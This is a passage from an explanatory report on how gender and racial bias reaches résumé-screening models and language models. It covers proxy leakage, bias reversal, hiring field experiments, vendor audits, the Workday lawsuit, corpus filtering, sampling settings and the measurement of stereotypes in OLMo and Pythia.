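Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also trained scorers on the biased scores and checked how many of the 100 best applicants, as ranked by the unbiased scores, reached each scorer's top 100. With the original biographies, 90% to 98% of the best men and 35% to 47% of the best women did. With the stripped biographies, 78% to 86% of the men and 61% to 71% of the women did. Removing the obvious signs closed most of the gap, which is a good reason to do it, but qualified women still lost places to men in every version.

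### Real résumés

Real résumés are longer than these biographies and contain more clues to the applicant's sex. Parasurama and Sedoc obtained about 709,000 from applicants to eight American IT firms, along with each applicant's self-reported sex. Men and women often apply for different work, which would make their sex too easy to guess, so the researchers paired each man with a woman who had the same level of degree and field of study, similar skills, and experience within two years of his. This left 174,000 résumés from each sex.

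Leakage here is the chance that a classifier ranks a random man's résumé as more male than a random woman's, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking. A simple word-based classifier scored 0.85 on the full text. Removing names, email addresses and links lowered its score to 0.78, and removing gendered words such as "waitress" lowered it to 0.75. Removing hobbies as well left it at 0.75. BigBird, a more capable language model, scored 0.82 on the same stripped text.

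The terms that most strongly marked a résumé as a woman's included "Wellesley", a women's college in Massachusetts, and "Grace" and "Hopper", presumably from the Grace Hopper conference for women in computing. "Eagle" and "scout" marked men. Among verbs, "overhauled" and "founded" were associated with men, and "organized" and "volunteered" with women. Neither "executed" nor "captured" is among the 20 verbs that most strongly identified men. This does not support the Reuters source's detail about those two verbs, but it does not refute it either, because Amazon's applicants were different people.

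Parasurama and Sedoc went on deleting, starting with the most telling terms:

| Further terms deleted | BigBird's score for guessing sex |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 |

The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which applicants the firms had called back. Its accuracy held until the score for guessing sex had dropped to about 0.70, then fell because the deletions were now removing information about the job. The 0.54 may be too low, because the researchers did not retrain BigBird after each round, and a retrained model could have found new clues in the remaining words. Amazon's engineers neutralised a handful of terms, far fewer than 40,000.

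Hobbies made little difference in that test, but strongly stereotyped ones can matter a great deal. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and added interests chosen to signal sex or ethnicity, such as building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women. They asked a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to guess the applicant's sex, and scored its guesses on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.47 with no interests listed. It rose to 0.77 when the résumés listed clubs and similar activities, 0.86 with volunteering as well, and 0.98 with hobbies too. Human volunteers who saw the complete résumés scored 0.96. These figures are closer to a worst case than to what ordinary applications would produce, because few people's interests follow the stereotypes so neatly.

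Software that helps people write résumés can also add proxies for gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) took 30 real German job-seekers' profiles without names, attached 40 different names to each, and had language models write the résumés. Any consistent difference between men's and women's versions therefore came from the names. The researchers then deleted the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms. A simple classifier could still tell which résumés had started with a woman's name 82.5% of the time for ChatGPT and 87.7% for Gemini.

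The most reliable clue to the applicant's sex was "Fachkraft", a neutral German word for a skilled worker. The models used it more often for women, while ChatGPT tended to use the male or female form, "Fachmann" or "Fachfrau", when the applicant was a man. Merging those two forms into one neutral form did not hide the pattern, because "Fachkraft" remained a separate word. Guesses about whether the name was German or Turkish were close to chance, so one trait can leak without another. Leininger and colleagues also warn that being able to recover a trait does not prove discrimination. If a scorer's labels and comparison group were fair, as in Case A, its training would not push it to mark women down, even if it could identify every one.

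### When there are too few women to learn from

Case A assumes that exactly 10% of every group gets hired. In real records the hiring rate varies by chance, most of all for rare words. Suppose the name of a women's college is on 20 of the 10,000 résumés in Case A. On average two of those 20 applicants are hired, which gives the name a weight of zero. But there is a 27% chance that only one is hired, and then the weight is about −0.75, a heavier penalty than real discrimination produced in Case B. If four are hired, the weight is about +0.81. There is also a 12% chance that none are, and then the formula includes the logarithm of zero, which has no finite value. Engineers usually deal with this by shrinking the weights of rare words or ignoring those words.

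A university on 2,000 résumés is much safer. Its weight would stay within about 0.15 of zero in 95 out of 100 such histories.

*Conscientious Classification* (2019), a guide for data scientists, warns that underrepresentation can produce a discriminating classifier even when the process behind the data was unbiased. The larger group dominates the training, and the model may never learn what distinguishes a strong candidate in the smaller one. Splitting the data makes this worse. If an employer divided the 10,000 résumés in Case A evenly among 50 models, each model would have six résumés containing "women's", and in more than half of the models none of those six applicants would have got the job. Nobody outside Amazon knows how many résumés each of its 500 models learned from, so chance may have added to the penalty in some of them. But chance would also have produced bonuses in others, so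 it is a poor explanation for a penalty across many models.

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) separate this problem from others by splitting a model's average error for each group into three parts. Variance is the error that comes from training on one particular sample of people rather than another. Bias, in a narrower statistical sense than elsewhere in this report, is the error that comes from a model being too simple to fit the group. Noise is the error that remains because the recorded information cannot fully predict the outcome. The difference in error between two groups is the sum of the differences in these parts.

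More data mainly reduces variance. Chen and colleagues found that a group's error falls roughly as αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of people from that group, α and β describe how fast the error shrinks, and δ is the error that no amount of similar data will remove. If β is 0.5 and α is the same for both sexes, the part that shrinks is about 2.4 times as large for 1,500 women as for 8,500 men, and having four times as many women would halve the women's figure. Reducing noise requires a different remedy, such as recording something new about each applicant. Extra records also do not correct biased labels, which Chen and colleagues deliberately left out of their analysis.

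## When past hiring decisions pass on discrimination, and when they do not

A recruiter's prejudice can carry over to a model trained on their decisions, as the common phrase "bias in, bias out" suggests. In Case B, an employer hired women at half the rate of equally capable men, and the scorer learned to penalise a word that only women used. But Rambachan and Roth (2019) showed in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that such prejudice can also push a model in the opposite direction, depending on which outcome the model learns to predict.

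### The higher bar

Their argument begins with a gap in employers' records, which show job performance only for the people they hired. The records also leave out things the recruiter sees, such as how a candidate handles an interview. In this argument, a prejudiced recruiter judges ability correctly but demands more of it from the disfavoured group.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply with identical résumés. The interviews reveal four groups of 25 among the men, with an 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% chance of doing the job well, and the same four groups among the women. The recruiter hires any man whose chance is at least 50%, but requires at least 70% from a woman. The firm therefore takes on 50 men, of whom 35 do well, and 25 women, of whom 20 do well. What a model learns from these records depends on the label:

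| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Score for men | Score for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiter hired the person | All applicants | 50% | 25% |
| The recruiter hired the person, who then did well | All applicants | 35% | 20% |
| The person did well | Only those hired | 70% | 80% |

A model reproduces the recruiter's prejudice if it copies the recruiter's decisions or counts every rejected applicant as a failure. But a model trained only on the performance of those hired rates women higher, because the women in its records had to meet a higher standard to be hired. Rambachan and Roth call this effect bias reversal. If the recruiter had treated everyone alike, the same model would have given both sexes 70%.

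In symbols, the performance model's prediction for a woman with résumé x is

μ(x) + E[U | U ≥ c + τ − μ(x)]

Here μ(x) is the average performance of all women with that résumé, and U is how far above or below that average a particular woman is, judging from her interview. The ordinary hiring bar is c, and τ is the extra amount the recruiter demands from women. E[U | …] is the average of U among the women who clear the raised bar. Raising τ excludes the weakest of these women, so the average can't fall. In the example, μ(x) and c are both 0.5 and τ is 0.2. Only the women with a U of 0.3 are hired, so the prediction is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

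This does not make the model fair or accurate. The true average is 50% for both sexes, so the prejudice made the estimate for women less accurate, although in their favour. If the recruiter had instead set a lower bar for women and hired every woman with at least a 40% chance of doing well, 60% of the women hired would have done well, and the model would have ranked women below men. Rambachan and Roth point out that affirmative action could in this way produce a model that disadvantages the people the policy was meant to help.

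They checked the argument on New York police records from 2008 to 2013, where prejudice means searching Black pedestrians on weaker grounds. They deleted some searches to simulate different degrees of police bias. As the bias grew, a model that predicted who was carrying contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the people stopped, while a model that predicted whom the police would search placed more of them there. The mechanism therefore works on realistic data, but the bias was artificial and the records weren't about hiring.

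### Where the argument can fail

Rambachan and Roth's argument is weakest when the outcome is a performance rating, because they assume that the recorded outcome is free of bias. In the example, 20 of the 25 women hired did well. If managers overlook the good work of five of those 20, the women's recorded success rate falls to 60%, below the men's 70%, and the model favors men. Overlooking one in eight of the women who did well is enough to remove their advantage. Amazon's later system, which reportedly learned from performance reviews, would have had the same weakness.

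The recruiter's private information also has to help predict ability. If the recruiter learned nothing about ability from the interviews, the 25 women hired would perform no better than the average woman applicant, and the higher bar would not show up in the performance records. If the recruiter hired no women, there would be no records of women's performance to learn from.

The model must also be able to tell men from women, either directly or through proxies. A model that could not would give everyone in the example the same score, 73%, because 55 of the 75 people hired did well. The penalty in Case B came through proxies, which would produce an advantage here. Rambachan and Roth show that the effect can be in either direction when the model can only partly infer a person's sex. They leave open what happens with other kinds of discrimination, such as when a recruiter relies on stereotypes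 or finds one group harder to assess.

### A field experiment with software engineers

A model trained to predict an unpromising label can still improve on the recruiters it learned from if those recruiters were inconsistent. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) sets out the reasoning and describes a field experiment at a large company.

Suppose a recruiter repeatedly has one interview to give and two applicants to choose from. One went to a famous university and has a 20% chance of passing the interview. The other went to an obscure one and has a 60% chance. The recruiter prefers the famous university, but on 30 days out of 100 picks the other applicant on a whim. The records then show 18 job offers to graduates of the obscure university (60% of 30) and 14 to graduates of the famous one (20% of 70). A model trained to predict offers will choose the stronger applicant,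 from the obscure university, every time.

A more consistent recruiter would have left worse data. If only 20 choices in 100 had gone to the applicant from the obscure university, the records would contain 12 offers to that applicant and 16 to the favoured one. The model would then never pick the stronger applicant, whom the recruiter picked 20% of the time. To break even, the disfavoured applicant needs a p₀/(p₀ + p₁) share of the recruiter's choices, where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of passing for the favoured and the disfavoured applicant. Here that share is 25%. If the two applicants were equally good, it would be 50%, and the model would turn any steady preference into complete exclusion. In this simplified example, the recruiter's inconsistency helps only applicants who are clearly better than those the recruiter prefers.

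For the experiment, the company trained a model on several hundred thousand software engineering job applications from the previous four years. The model used education, work history, listed skills and the other words on the résumé. The label was whether the applicant had received an offer, and applicants the company had never interviewed counted as failures. This labeling resembles the second row of the table above, where the model inherits bias.

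Over about a year, the model scored some 40,000 new applicants and flagged about 800 as having at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company interviewed a random half of these without screening them first and put the rest through the usual human screening. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment. Human screeners would have interviewed about half of the flagged applicants anyway, and about a fifth withdrew, so the useful evidence comes from the remaining 30%, whom the screeners would have rejected.

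Of these applicants, 37% passed their interviews. They were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than applicants whom both the model and the screeners had approved, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, a modest but useful difference. Cowgill measured productivity by the lines of code each person added or deleted, which is a crude measure.

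Cowgill also writes that the model increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less selective colleges and people without a referral. This claim is less well supported than the overall results, because the sections on differences between groups and on the role of noise consist only of headings in the March 2020 draft. The experiment is good evidence that a model trained on a firm's past decisions can find capable people its recruiters overlooked, but much weaker evidence that such a model reduces discrimination against women.

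The benefit might not last, either. When screeners knew that the model had approved an applicant, they agreed with it 85% of the time, compared with 60% when they judged independently. If recruiters defer to a model, their decisions become more consistent, and the next model has fewer accidental experiments to learn from.

### Interviewing people in order to learn about them

An employer can deliberately seek out applicants about whom its records contain little information, rather than rely on accidents. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, designed a model that does this and tested it on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone and hired only about one in ten of those it interviewed.

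The researchers built two models. The conventional one used the outcomes of past interviews to estimate each applicant's chance of getting the job if interviewed, and chose the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploring model made the same kind of estimate but ranked applicants by an optimistic version of it, so that uncertainty counted in their favour.

For example, suppose both models give two applicants a 10% chance. The first applicant's estimate is based on 900 similar people the company has interviewed, and has a margin of about one percentage point. The second's is based on only 36 people and has a margin of about five points. The exploring model adds the margin to each estimate, so it compares 11% with 15% and interviews the second applicant, who is from the less familiar group. Each result then goes into the training data, which lowers the estimates for such applicants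 if they do badly. If they do well, the company has found people it would otherwise have missed.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The conventional model was much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, but it cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. The exploring model was almost as good at finding such people, and it more than doubled the recruiters' share of Black and Hispanic interviewees without a quota. A version without access to race, ethnicity or sex also chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

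Both models chose more women than the recruiters did, so the same records had different effects on different groups. Women made up 33% of applicants and 34% of hires, which is close to the even-handed hiring of Case A. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but less than 5% of hires. The researchers' data do not show how much of that gap was due to discrimination, but a model that selects applicants similar to past hires will tend to reproduce the gap.

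Li and colleagues simulated these models' choices on records from 2016 to 2019, so no real applicant's interview depended on them. They had to estimate what would have happened to people the company never interviewed. The models did better than the recruiters under three different methods, which makes the result more believable. Whether someone was hired also reflects the company's judgement rather than how well that person does the job. For the few employees with performance ratings or promotions on record, the models' scores seemed to match later success better than the scores of a model trained to imitate recruiters.

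One of the three methods is also relevant to Rambachan and Roth's argument. The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were much stricter than others. If the strict screeners had noticed signs of ability that the records missed, the people they approved should have done better at interview, but they did not. A higher bar at this stage therefore seems to have given the applicants who faced it fewer interviews, without the stronger track record that bias reversal requires. This is not surprising, since screeners saw little beyond the application. Interviewers have more information that the records miss, so bias reversal is more plausible in data on people who have passed the interview.

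### Why Amazon's result looks different

Amazon's program penalised signs that a candidate was a woman, while the models in both of these studies apparently gave women more opportunities. Part of the explanation may be that the studies compared models with the recruiters they might replace, whereas the evidence about Amazon concerns how the program treated certain words and colleges. Nobody has published how many women Amazon's recruiters would have chosen from the same candidates.

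Cowgill shows that a model can penalize a group and still help it, if the people it replaces penalize the group more. Suppose recruiters halve a woman's odds of an interview, while a scorer gives the word "women's" on her résumé a weight of −0.3, which lowers her odds by about a quarter. Replacing the recruiters with the scorer improves her chances, even though its weights show a penalty. The Reuters report does not rule this out for Amazon's program, but it offers no evidence for it.

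The models also differed in what they learned and how well they learned it. Both later studies used a recorded outcome, an offer or a hire, as the label. Amazon's label is unknown, and its models may have worked as in Case C. Cowgill's model covered one kind of job in one place and learned from several hundred thousand past applications, whereas Amazon built 500 models from an undisclosed number of résumés. Amazon's program gave almost random results, so it could hardly have found good candidates of either sex whom recruiters had missed.

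### One vendor and 156 employers

Many employers buy their screening software from a vendor, so the same vendor's models screen applicants at multiple companies. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of one such vendor, pymetrics, from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

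Pymetrics assessed applicants with online games instead of résumés. Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, speed of thought and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its own database. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees. The model recommended new applicants whose play was more like those employees' play than like the random profiles. On average the models recommended 58% of applicants for a position, and employers probably rejected most of the others without a person considering them.

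Earlier research by pymetrics had pooled all the applications and found no gap large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people, a ratio of 0.90. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and pooling can hide a large gap in one job among small gaps in others.

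In a hypothetical example, ten positions each have 100 white and 100 Black applicants, and a separate model for each position recommends 60 of the white applicants. Nine of the models recommend 57 of the Black applicants, but the tenth recommends only 30. The ratio of the Black recommendation rate to the white rate is 0.50 for the tenth position, far below the threshold, but 0.905 for all ten together.

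Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position that had at least 30 applicants of known race. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.87% | 14.74% |
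| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if rates had matched the top group's | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Adverse impact against women was rare, occurring in 1.75% of models. The true totals for race may be higher than those in the table, because about 60% of applicants gave no race and the researchers had to exclude positions where too few did. The choice between pooled and separate tests also matters for regulation. A 2021 New York City law requires bias audits of hiring software, and the city's worked example appears to pool data across jobs and even employers.

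One possible cause is the way pymetrics trained its models. As in Case C, a model trained to distinguish current employees from a wider pool will give higher scores for whatever sets the employees apart. If a client's analysts were mostly white, and white and Black people played one of the games slightly differently on average, the model could favour the style of play more common among white people, even if the client had always hired fairly.

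However, Bommasani and colleagues did not test that explanation, and their data can't establish it. They had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, and they could not see how pymetrics developed each model. The games might have suited some groups better than others. Pymetrics also tried to remove group differences from every model before releasing it, and outside researchers it funded confirmed that it had done so for the seven models they inspected. The gaps may therefore have appeared because the applicants differed from the people pymetrics had tested its models on. To find out how much the training data contributed, someone would have to retrain the models on different employees and rescore the same applicants.

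Using the same vendor also links employers' decisions. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Employers shared 42 of the models, so the employees one company chose as examples may have affected whom another considered. However, when pymetrics scored a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52.

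### The Workday lawsuit

Thousands of employers use Workday's software to handle job applications, and the company faces the most prominent American lawsuit over automated screening. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Hale (2026) reported in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* that Mobley says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against the company.

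The current dispute is over who may sue together. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to reject nationwide classes that it says could include millions of applicants, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined an age discrimination claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that employers made the decisions, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It adds that the applicants report the same rejections and lack of response from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That makes it harder to infer from a rejection that the software was responsible, but it does not show that the software treated people equally at the 112 employers with the feature on. The court has not yet ruled, and a hearing is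 set for 9 March 2027.

The case has so far revealed little about training data. It concerns three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the employer's requirements, and the third finds past applicants who might suit a new opening. Workday says that two companies built them and trained them on different data. Bot Mutiny's summary does not identify the data or the labels, if there were any. A feature that matches skills to a job posting might not have learned from hiring decisions, in which case any bias in it would have another cause. The plaintiffs' expert could not analyse ages, because the data Workday handed over did not include them, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

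## How associations in text reach a language model's output

The résumé scorers described so far learned from employers' records about people, but a language model learns associations from ordinary text. How many of these associations reach its output depends on which pages the developers keep, what the model learns from those pages, and how the software picks each word.

### Which pages stay in the corpus

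Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, the web archive behind *Bias in Bios*, and developers discard most of it. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined this process for C4, a corpus made from pages that Common Crawl gathered in April 2019. Its developers started with 1.1 billion English pages and kept about 365 million. They deleted lines that had fewer than three words or no closing punctuation, then dropped pages with fewer than five sentences. They also dropped every page that contained any word from a public blocklist of obscene and offensive terms.

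Without the blocklist, 395 million pages would have passed the filters. The list removed about 8% of those pages, which held 21% of the words. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the pages that stayed, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American English and of text about LGBTQ+ people. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 corpora for African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. Their software identified 447,032 such pages in C4 before the blocklist was applied and 280,604 after. The blocklist removed 37% of these pages, about five times the rate for pages in general. The remaining pages made up 0.07% of C4. The share was 0.12% in Dolma,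 the corpus behind the Allen Institute's first OLMo models, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, whose developers kept only pages they rated as highly educational.

These counts are rough and probably too high. Three native speakers with linguistics training read a sample of the C4 pages. They found features of the variety in 45% of the texts the software had labeled with 50% to 60% confidence, but in only 23% of those it had labeled with more than 90% confidence. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

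The readers also judged that 51% of the C4 texts with such features probably did not come from a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and some were advertisements from company accounts that imitated the dialect. A model could learn a caricature of the dialect from such text, however much of it the corpus held. The blocklist did some good, since the readers found a higher proportion of inappropriate and stereotyped texts among pages from the version without it. They still judged that about a quarter of the texts in the filtered version reinforced stereotypes, although they agreed no better than chance on which ones.

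Many developers now also use quality classifiers. A common kind compares each page with reference text they consider good, such as Wikipedia, and keeps the pages that resemble it most. This is the comparison from Case C, with Wikipedia in place of the past hires. It can penalise anything that sets a group's writing apart from the reference text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested a copy of the filter behind the language model GPT-3 on articles from American high-school newspapers. The researchers expected schools in wealthier areas to write in the formal, professional style that such a filter rates highly. *AboutMe* (2024) used self-descriptions from websites to document what English-language filters remove.

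The same trade-offs appear in corpora for other languages. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a Somali corpus whose developers scored each page by how many of its five-character sequences also appear in Wikipedia text. They acknowledge that this lowers the scores of news articles full of Somali names, regardless of how well the articles are written. *PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish models, describes a classifier trained on documents that people had rated by hand, so its labels reflect the raters' tastes. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on an Arabic corpus, accepts that filtering may discard a little useful text because it removes much more poor text.

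Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters on web pages in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, although one would expect formal reference text to make a filter remove more African American Language.

Filters can only keep text that is already online. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcripts of ordinary conversation in African American Language above tweets and song lyrics, but such transcripts are scarce on the web. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter. The amount of text available also varies by country. Dodge and colleagues found that for every 10,000 pages in C4 from servers in the United States, there were about 340 from India, ten from the Philippines,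 six from Pakistan and three from Nigeria, all countries with tens of millions of English speakers. Writers don't always live where the server is, but that could hardly explain gaps this large.

### What next-word prediction rewards

Suppose the words "The nurse said that" appear many times in a corpus, and the next word is "she" in 80% of cases and "he" in the other 20%. Let q be the probability the model gives to "she". The usual penalty in pretraining is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, so the average penalty is

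L(q) = −[0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q)]

The penalty is smallest when q is 0.8, where it equals 0.50. It rises to 0.69 for a model that splits the probability evenly, with a q of 0.5, and to 0.93 for one that almost always predicts "she", with a q of 0.99. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in its corpus, and away from both a fairer split and a more extreme one. If the corpus is biased, the model that fits it best is biased too, as with the synthetic résumé scorers.

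Few real sentences repeat word for word, so a model has to estimate most probabilities from similar sentences. If a sentence about a nurse on a night shift was not in its training data, the probability it gives "she" depends on other text about nurses, hospitals and shifts. Researchers therefore study which words tend to appear together.

Their usual measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two words co-occur with how often they would if they were unrelated:

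PMI(u, v) = log₂[P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

P(u) and P(v) are the shares of sentences containing each word, and P(u, v) is the share containing both. A PMI of zero means that the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and each additional point means twice as often relative to chance. For example, an invented corpus might have 10,000 sentences, with "he" in 4,000, "she" in 2,000, "nurse" in 100 and "engineer" in 100.

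| Pair | Sentences with both | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse, she | 60 | 20 | 1.58 |
| nurse, he | 20 | 40 | −1.00 |
| engineer, she | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| engineer, he | 50 | 40 | 0.32 |

"Engineer" appears with "he" two and a half times as often as with "she", yet its PMI with both words is close to zero because "he" is twice as common throughout the corpus. By this measure, the corpus shows a strong gender stereotype about nurses and hardly any about engineers. A model that learned from it would still write "he" for about 71% of engineers, since its output depends on the raw proportions, 50 to 20. Women can be missing from a model's output because the corpus links a job with men, or because it mentions men more often overall.

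Dodge and colleagues made an early attempt to connect such patterns with a model's answers. They asked UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, 294,000 questions that each named people from two ethnic groups, such as which of the two was a bad driver. The questions gave no information that could settle the answer. The answers were among the most favourable for "Jewish" and the least favourable for "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in the same paragraph as "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles.

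That is consistent with the model's bias coming from the corpus, but it is weak evidence. With only two groups, the corpus and the model would favour the same one half the time by chance.

### How the software picks a word

A model might give "she" a probability of 80% after "nurse". If the software draws each word in proportion to the model's probabilities, about 800 of 1,000 people who ask for a story about a nurse would get a story about a woman. If the software always takes the most likely word, all 1,000 would get a story about a woman from the same model.

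Common settings fall between these two. A temperature below 1 favors the most likely words. The software raises each word's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely words, adding them until their combined probability reaches a limit such as 90%. The table shows how often the software would write "she" if "he" were the only alternative.

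| Probability of "she" | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.7 | Top-p 0.9 | Always the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 64% | 60% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 88% | 80% | 100% |
| 95% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The way text is sampled from a model can amplify bias after training has ended, and a developer could undo this part of the amplification by changing a sampling setting. If a model had learned its corpus perfectly, sampling from its unadjusted probabilities would not amplify the corpus's bias.

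### Occupations in Dolma and in OLMo's stories

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, studied OLMo 7B because they could access both the model's output and the corpus it was trained on, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they took up to 100,000 Dolma documents, found the sentences that mentioned the occupation, and counted gendered words such as "she", "mother", "he" and "uncle". Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" leaned furthest towards women, at 84.8%. For most occupations, women were also scarcer in the corpus than in the American workforce.

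To study the model's output, the researchers prompted OLMo 7B with 23 openings to complete, such as "On a typical day, the" followed by an occupation. They used differently worded prompts for two post-trained versions of the model, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and another, called Instruct, that also went through direct preference optimization. They collected 50 responses for each combination of prompt, occupation and sampling setting, for a total of more than three million texts. They counted a text as female or male only if all its gendered words were of that gender, and discarded the rest.

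Their stereotype score for an occupation is how far its share of female words is from 50%. An occupation with 20% or 80% female words scores 0.30. The highest possible score is 0.50.

| | Dolma corpus | Base model | Fine-tuned | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average stereotype score | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Protective service, such as police | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
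| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average change in women's share from the corpus | – | −8.5 points | +10.5 points | +27.1 points |

The score does not show whether an occupation leans towards men or women. Dolma and the Instruct model both average 0.25, but Dolma mostly under-represents women and the Instruct model mostly over-represents them. The score also uses an even split as its standard, so even a corpus that accurately describes an occupation in which women hold 90% of the jobs scores 0.40.

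A sector's score can hide stereotypes about particular jobs. Dolma's score for cleaning is 0.02, but one of that sector's four occupations, "homemaker", scores 0.35 by itself. Averaging the four occupations' scores would give at least 0.09, so the researchers apparently combined the occupations in each sector before measuring the distance, which let opposite leanings cancel out.

Across occupations, the share of women in the base model's output closely followed the share in its training corpus, Dolma. The correlation can't show which sentences produced which associations, but Dolma was the model's only source of text, so the associations must have come from there in some form. The correlation was moderate to low in the post-trained versions because of their later training. The prompts may also explain part of the difference, since the post-trained versions were asked to describe a specific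 person, while the base model was given half a sentence to finish.

Some of the base model's extra 8.5 points of imbalance, which Thaler and colleagues describe as bias amplification, could come from their counting method. They counted words in the corpus but whole texts in the output, and discarding mixed texts can exaggerate an imbalance. Suppose a model chose every pronoun independently and made 30% of them female. Of the texts with two pronouns, 9% would be entirely female and 49% entirely male, so after the mixed texts were discarded, women's share of the remaining texts would be 16%. The effect is much smaller in real stories, where pronouns usually refer to the same person and so agree with each other.

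Sampling settings seem to explain little of it. The researchers tried plain sampling, a temperature of 0.7, top-p sampling at 0.9, and sampling from the 40 most likely words. Together, the setting and the type of prompt explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. This result is weaker than it sounds because most of the variation is between occupations, and a low temperature pushes female-leaning and male-leaning jobs in opposite directions, so its effects partly cancel in such an analysis. The researchers also didn't test always choosing the most likely word, which should amplify an imbalance most.

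### When a model learns stereotypes

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked what models absorbed over the course of training, whereas the OLMo 7B results came from a finished model. The study used more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Most of the work used OLMo 2, the successor to OLMo, and Pythia, a set of older models built for this kind of research.

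The tests consist of paired sentences, one with a stereotype and one without, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. One test, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 pairs covering ten kinds of bias, and another, StereoSet, has 2,106 covering four. These are the CrowS-Pairs scores for the smallest OLMo 2 model:

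| Stage of training | All pairs | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1% | 56.9% | 20.7% |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9% | 59.7% | 34.2% |
| 7% of pretraining | 58.1% | 63.4% | 43.2% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 64.7% | 43.2% |
| After post-training | 59.7% | 65.6% | 44.1% |

The overall score made 88% of its total rise in the first 7% of pretraining. Language ability also grew fastest in this period. The model made 72% of its eventual gain on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

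The change from a model's untrained score is a better measure of what it learned than the distance from 50%, the score usually taken to mean no bias. The untrained model in the first row had learned nothing about religion, yet it picked the stereotyped sentence in only 20.7% of the religion pairs. This is probably because an untrained model assigns about the same probability to every word-piece, so its score depends on how the words in each sentence divide into pieces. The religion score never reached 50%, but it more than doubled in pretraining, while the gender score started high and rose by less than eight points.

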